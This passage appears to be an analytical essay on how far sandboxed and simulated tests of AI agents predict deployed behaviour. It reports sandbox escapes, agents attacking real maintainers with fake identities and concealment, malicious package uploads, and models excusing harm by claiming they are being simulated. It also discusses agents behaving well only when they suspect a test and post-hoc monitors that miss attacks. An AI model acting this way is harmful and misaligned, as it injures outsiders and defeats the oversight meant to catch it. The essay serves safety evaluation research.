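*The Off-Support Barrier* (Watanabe, 2026) used the July incident to argue that training cannot guarantee that a model will follow a rule such as "do not leave the sandbox". Two models can behave identically in every situation their training data covers and differently outside it. If the rule concerns those other situations, one model may obey it while the other breaks it, and the data cannot distinguish them. Giving existing examples more weight does not help. The developer would have to add examples of the new situations, and a more capable model will keep finding situations the data does not cover.

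In Watanabe's view, penalties do not solve this. A large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty weight λ, and an extremely large λ is dangerous because it greatly magnifies small errors in the training system's estimate of whether a violation has occurred. He concluded that training should make bad behaviour less likely, while the environment enforces the few rules that are both critical and exact, such as allowing no outside connections.

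The formal result is sound, but it does not describe the July incident very well. Watanabe wrote before OpenAI and METR published their reports. He assumed that the agents wanted the answer key, so he recommended putting the answers where no agent could reach them. The agents could already produce the flags they needed and were looking for information about the scorer, so hiding the answers might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI also found that probing and cheating had occurred during training and had earned reward. For those behaviours, the problem was that training rewarded the wrong response, not that it lacked relevant examples.

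His argument for hard limits does not depend on those details, since a model cannot break a rule that the environment enforces, however large the reward. The 700 agents that joined the attack show how little a developer can rely on a model's restraint when its training has gone wrong.

But even a limit that works regardless of a model's goals can fail if the model is capable enough. "A sandbox is a specification, not a law of physics", Watanabe wrote, since the software that enforces it has faults of its own. OpenAI's sandbox failed against agents that were unusually good at finding such faults, the ability that ExploitGym is designed to measure. Once the agents had a route to the internet, the remaining safeguards did not stop them from reaching Hugging Face, whereas a working impact penalty would still have applied outside the sandbox.

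The September escape somewhat supports OpenAI's decision to keep strengthening containment instead of abandoning it. An agent got out again, but it only sent queries to a chatbot, and the company stopped training within days. One smaller incident is weak evidence, though, because this agent was working on a search task and may not have tried anything more harmful.

Hard limits also require the developer to know which rules to enforce. Watanabe acknowledged that a proof can show whether a rule holds but not which rules matter. OpenAI had intended its agents to work in isolation. Its network controls covered direct connections, but nothing prevented the agents from leaving notes for one another in a service for installing software.

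## What a test under limits can show about a model released from them

Containment can protect outsiders during a test, but developers usually plan to lift the limits because customers want a model that can act in the world. Barnett would drop the impact penalty at deployment. OpenAI will keep its models offline during training only until it has stronger security, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The test results then describe how the model behaved under limits that no longer apply.

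Suppose the box-moving robot crosses a test room a thousand times without breaking anything, then smashes a vase on its first day in a house. The test room may have contained no vase. The robot may have recognised the test room and been careful only there. Or the room may have been a simulation in which vases were harder to knock over than real ones. The developer can add a vase or improve the simulation. A robot that recognises the test is harder to deal with, because it may recognise the improved room too.

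An impact penalty can keep a test from revealing a harmful plan, just as testing in an empty room can. Suppose a careful plan earns a reward of 0.8 and has no impact, while a destructive plan earns 1.0 and has an impact of 0.5. If the penalty weight μ is 1, the destructive plan scores only 0.5 after the penalty, so the robot always picks the careful one. When the developer removes the penalty, the robot switches to the destructive plan on its next run, though its goal has not changed and it has not deceived anyone. Even a thousand test runs with the penalty in place would not have shown that the robot would switch.

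### AISI's tests on the live internet

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran tests in which the models had the opportunity to cause harm. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to break into. The agents had open internet access, as a human attacker would, and AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, as OpenAI had in its own July test.

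In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are weak evidence. If the other five models misbehaved as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, in one run out of 35, there would still be a 28% chance of seeing no misbehavior in 44 runs.

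In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

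AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but wrote that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July only because general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI then stopped all the runs within about an hour. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, as Scientific American also noted, so they had not broken out of anything.

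The task contributed to the misbehavior. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no solution existed within the permitted scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, either. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

### What a sealed test would have missed

On a sealed range, the agent could not have found the maintainer or sent messages. AISI would have recorded a failed attempt at the challenge, perhaps with remarks in the chain of thought about attacking outside software. It would not have learned that an agent would deceive strangers for the sake of a test, and it might have underestimated the agents' skill, since they needed the internet to download tools.

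In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic wrote that its own audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe either. It had learned of the problem from four accidents of its own, in which a configuration error gave Claude models internet access when they were supposed to be working offline. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

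These discoveries were valuable, but the people who bore the risk had not agreed to take part. The discoveries also didn't require a live connection. After the incidents, AISI and Anthropic built simulated versions of the internet in which Mythos 5 often attacked outsiders, and they could have built these earlier if they had thought of the right scenario. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. The live internet produced that combination by accident. Occasional exposure to real conditions may therefore reveal what designers failed to imagine, but once they know what to look for, they can move most of the testing back into a sealed environment.

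### Repeating the attack in simulation

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's attempt to measure how common the behaviour was. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which a model receives a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts to break into it. Another model, Claude Opus 5, made up the outside services' responses, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real person. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read each model's chain of thought to look for its reasons and for statements that the responses were fabricated.

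| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that responses were fabricated | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
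| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% | practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller or it were more skilled. Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, because it ran out of working memory before the end of 153 of its 200 runs.

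Anthropic built a similar test, with a challenge whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Mythos 5 was by far the worst of the three in both tests, but the rates for Mythos 5.1 differed by a factor of about a hundred. Part of the difference is that Anthropic also counted acts such as faking an identity. Its automated auditor also tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

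The choice of scenario matters even for a single model. Anthropic re-created a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and Mythos 5 never carried it out. A developer who had run only that test would have estimated its attack rate at 0%. How models rank in such tests may predict their behaviour in deployment better than the percentages do, but the ranking is also unreliable if some models recognise the test more often than others.

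### Recognising the test

Järviniemi and colleagues separate two kinds of recognition because they bias results in opposite directions. A model may notice that its surroundings are simulated and do things it would not do to real people, so the test overstates the danger. Or it may suspect that someone is testing its alignment and behave better than usual, so the test understates it.

The first kind makes GPT-6 Astra's result hard to interpret. Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that the responses were fabricated. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they do not show how often Astra would attack real people.

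Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs while working on the task. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less but were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so AISI could not tell whether they were better aligned or just better at recognising the test.

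Mythos 5's two figures also differ because a model may be able to work out that it is being tested without noticing this unprompted. A model that rarely mentions the possibility may still be able to act on it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), an earlier AISI study, examined both the tendency and the ability of models to distinguish tests from deployment, using simulated work as a research assistant in an AI laboratory.

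An agent can also find signs that it is in a sandbox. When AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into one in April 2026, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though the institute had taken precautions against this (AISI, 2026).

Models also call real surroundings simulated. During the July incident, Mythos 5 wrote that "it seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Yet it continued to treat the developers of the GitHub-hosted project as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues add that OpenAI found such remarks about simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful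 behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said that nothing was real. That seems right, since a model that excuses harm this way will sometimes be wrong.

They also replayed the July incident with simulated responses, starting just before the attack. They added up to 16 statements to the model's summary of its earlier work, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. As the statements accumulated, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm someone. But it continued the attack in all 25 replays with all 16 statements. It still attacked in 3 of 25 replays when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to. Of the seven models in this comparison, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. Just asking a model what it would do can therefore give a false picture of what it does during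 a long task.

Limits on training may contribute to this habit. Anthropic trains its models largely in simulations, and suggests that this may have inclined them to conclude they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's RL training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were fake. But these excuses became less common as training went on, and Anthropic found no single cause of the model's biased reasoning. If this suggestion is correct, developers who contain training for safety also need to reward the model for behaving as if its actions had real consequences.

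### Whether tests must be unsafe or uninformative

Michael Cohen, who proposed the bait test, argued with several co-authors in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) that tests of sufficiently capable long-term planners are either unsafe or uninformative. If the test gives the agent a real chance to do harm, the agent may take it. If not, the agent can behave well until it is released.

A simple calculation shows what the argument requires. Let p be the probability that the agent assigns to being in a test. Let G be what it gains by its own goal from a harmful act if the situation is real, and L what it loses if the situation is a test and the developer retrains it or shuts it down. Ignoring the risk of getting caught outside a test, the agent acts only if

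(1 − p) · G > p · L

If G is 1 and L is 9, the agent acts only when p is below 10%, so a moderate suspicion that it is being tested is enough to keep it harmless. An agent with long-term plans loses all of them if the developer shuts it down, so its L may be very large.

The tester's only remaining option is a sealed simulation convincing enough to push p below the threshold, where the agent would reveal itself without hurting anyone. The argument therefore depends on three premises: the agent has goals that extend past the test, those goals conflict with the developer's, and no safe simulation is convincing enough to fool it. Cohen's bait test targets the first premise by using a myopic agent, which has little to lose by getting caught.

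Current evidence does not support the first premise. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise suspect that Mythos 5's bad reasoning was aimed at completing its task. A model without other goals has no reason to save its misbehaviour for later, and Mythos 5 misbehaved in 60% of AISI's simulated runs. In the argument, the planner holds back when it suspects a test, but Mythos 5 did nearly the reverse and treated the idea of a test as permission to misbehave.

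The third premise is closer to being true. Mythos 5 often misjudged whether its surroundings were real, but GPT-6 Astra usually recognised AISI's simulation as a simulation, and simulation awareness rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Recognition can also make a test uninformative even if the model has no long-term plan, because the model may have learned during training to behave well in situations that resemble an alignment test. Tests could therefore lose much of their value before anyone builds the kind of agent that worried Cohen and his co-authors.

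### What a sandbox result supports

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a way to decide how much to conclude from a limited test. They define an AI sandbox as a controlled environment for testing a system under bounded risk, with ways to isolate it, monitor it, intervene and preserve evidence. A sandbox result supports a claim about deployment only under assumptions about six things:

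- fidelity, or how closely the environment resembles the real one
- coverage of the relevant situations
- observability of what the system does
- containment
- transfer of the results to the real world
- governance of the experiment

They call it over-claiming to skip these assumptions and treat a sandbox result as a guarantee. In their example, the software that controls a robot arm passes many simulated tests, but the real arm then makes unsafe contact. The simulation may have idealised the gripper or the timing of the controls, or an object the testers never tried may have triggered behaviour that someone planted in the software. Each possibility needs its own kind of evidence, and repeating the same simulation would reveal none of them.

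Singh and colleagues therefore propose a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it requires. For example, AISI's results for Opus 5.5 directly support the claim that the model made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs of 100 simulated scenarios. The claim that it will not attack outsiders after release also requires evidence that it would behave the same way when it did not suspect a test. That evidence is weak, so the claim is too, and 3,000 more runs of the same scenarios would not strengthen it.

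AISI's live runs had a different weakness. They were realistic, and they showed conclusively that Mythos 5 would target real people under those conditions. But they were poor evidence that AISI could test the model safely, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened and relied on the agents not to misuse the internet.

The rule's strictness about simulated runs is useful, because developers can easily produce more of them and may want to count them as progress. But the rule does not supply the missing evidence. Somebody must still judge which kinds of evidence a claim needs and how weak each kind is, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to be lenient.

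### Correcting mistakes while they are small

Tests under limits can be worth running even if they don't predict how a model will behave in deployment, because they can find faults early, when a mistake does little harm and the developer can still change the model. Developers now look for such faults across the industry. Anthropic (2026), for example, ran simulated tests for serious misalignment on models from six companies, including its own.

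Anthropic's replays of its incidents show how easily a test can identify a fault and compare possible remedies. In the original situation, Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69% of replays, though often it only read information. Adding a registration record showing the company was years old made almost no difference. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's mistake was about whether it had permission, not whether the company was real, and a clearer prompt could have prevented it.

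Limited tests can also help correct a fault in training, although that takes more work. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 with additional tasks that rewarded the model for accepting legitimate obstacles instead of working around them. In simulated tests scored from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, while the version Anthropic chose averaged 4.1.

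That choice also shows the weakness of this approach. Before release, Anthropic had compared a version trained on a few early tasks of this kind with one trained without them. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic chose it, and now considers removing the tasks a mistake. The tests had detected something, but the difference was too small to outweigh an obvious practical advantage.

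In an online discussion of an interview with Alex Turner, a listener asked whether low-impact AI would let people build systems with possibly bad goals, watch them fail, fix the mistakes and try again. Turner replied that this was roughly true of small deployments, where the mistakes matter little for most goals. For example, a robot might drive to a distant part of the warehouse instead of smashing furniture irreversibly. He thought the approach was less clearly feasible or desirable for AI that transforms the world.

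The listener also asked whether "low impact" loses its meaning if people use the results of such experiments to build a high-impact system. Turner thought it does not, because by the end of the experiments the low-impact AI has not reduced what people can achieve, and what they build next is their own responsibility. This defends the concept but does not solve the developer's problem, because the next system may fail in ways that experiments with the low-impact one could not reveal.

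If a model does something harmful in 1% of its tasks, 300 test runs have about a 5% chance of missing it. At the same rate, a million tasks after release would include about 10,000 harmful acts. The developer can correct the model after the first few if each act only puts a robot in the wrong part of a warehouse, but may not get that chance if even one is irreversible.

### Loosening limits in stages

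A developer can also remove the limits in stages, testing the model at each one before moving to the next. In *Safety by Measurement*, Grey and Segerie (2025) recommend varying a model's affordances (the tools, resources and opportunities available to it) from minimal to maximal. Comparing the results gives a fuller picture than testing at a single setting. They also warn that evaluations can confirm a capability but never prove that one is absent, and this holds at every stage.

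With an impact penalty, it is possible to say exactly what each stage reveals. If the robot picks plan A over plan B, then A's penalised total is at least as high as B's. Writing g for the score before the penalty and R for the impact, this means

g(B) − g(A) ≤ μ · (R(B) − R(A))

The left side is the advantage that B would have without the penalty. In the earlier example, B is the destructive plan, with an impact of 0.5. At μ = 1, the robot's choice shows only that B's advantage is at most 0.5, and at μ = 0.6, that it is at most 0.3. The true advantage is 0.2, so the robot switches to B once μ falls below 0.4, and the developer sees the switch while some of the penalty is still in place.

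By the same formula, the limit on B's hidden advantage grows with B's impact, so the robot's good behaviour reveals least about the most destructive plans. At μ = 0.1, a plan with an impact of 5 could still have a hidden advantage of 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein's bounded task score helps. If g cannot exceed 1, a plan with an impact of 5 cannot become worthwhile until μ falls below 0.2, whereas plans with smaller impacts can become worthwhile at higher values of μ. As μ is lowered, the developer therefore has a chance of seeing minor damage before major damage, provided that the impact measure ranks the two correctly and the robot can gain from a plan that does only minor damage.

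Containment does not loosen as smoothly, because a model that could only read web pages can try to deceive a maintainer as soon as it is allowed to post messages. Developers can at least make the steps smaller. AISI had opened the whole internet to agents so that they could download tools, when a list of approved download sites might have been enough. Even a step this small needs testing, since OpenAI's agents first escaped through a service meant only for installing software.

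AISI has since gone through a similar sequence, though for its testing programme rather than for a single model. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It then tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and revised how it designs its tests. On 1 October it announced that most testing could resume, though more security work remained. Internet access now needs a specific justification, whereas in July the agents had it by default.

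Removing limits in stages offers little protection against the planner in Cohen's argument. It could behave well until the last limit is removed, as the agent in Hubinger's grid waits for training to end. The method suits models like Mythos 5, which misbehave as soon as they have a reason and an opportunity.

Even with those models, the developer has to notice the misbehaviour before moving on. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, would have caught Mythos 5's attack through the software library. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. With the chain of thought removed, leaving the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer who relied on the first version could have taken the lack of alerts as a reason to loosen the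 limits further.
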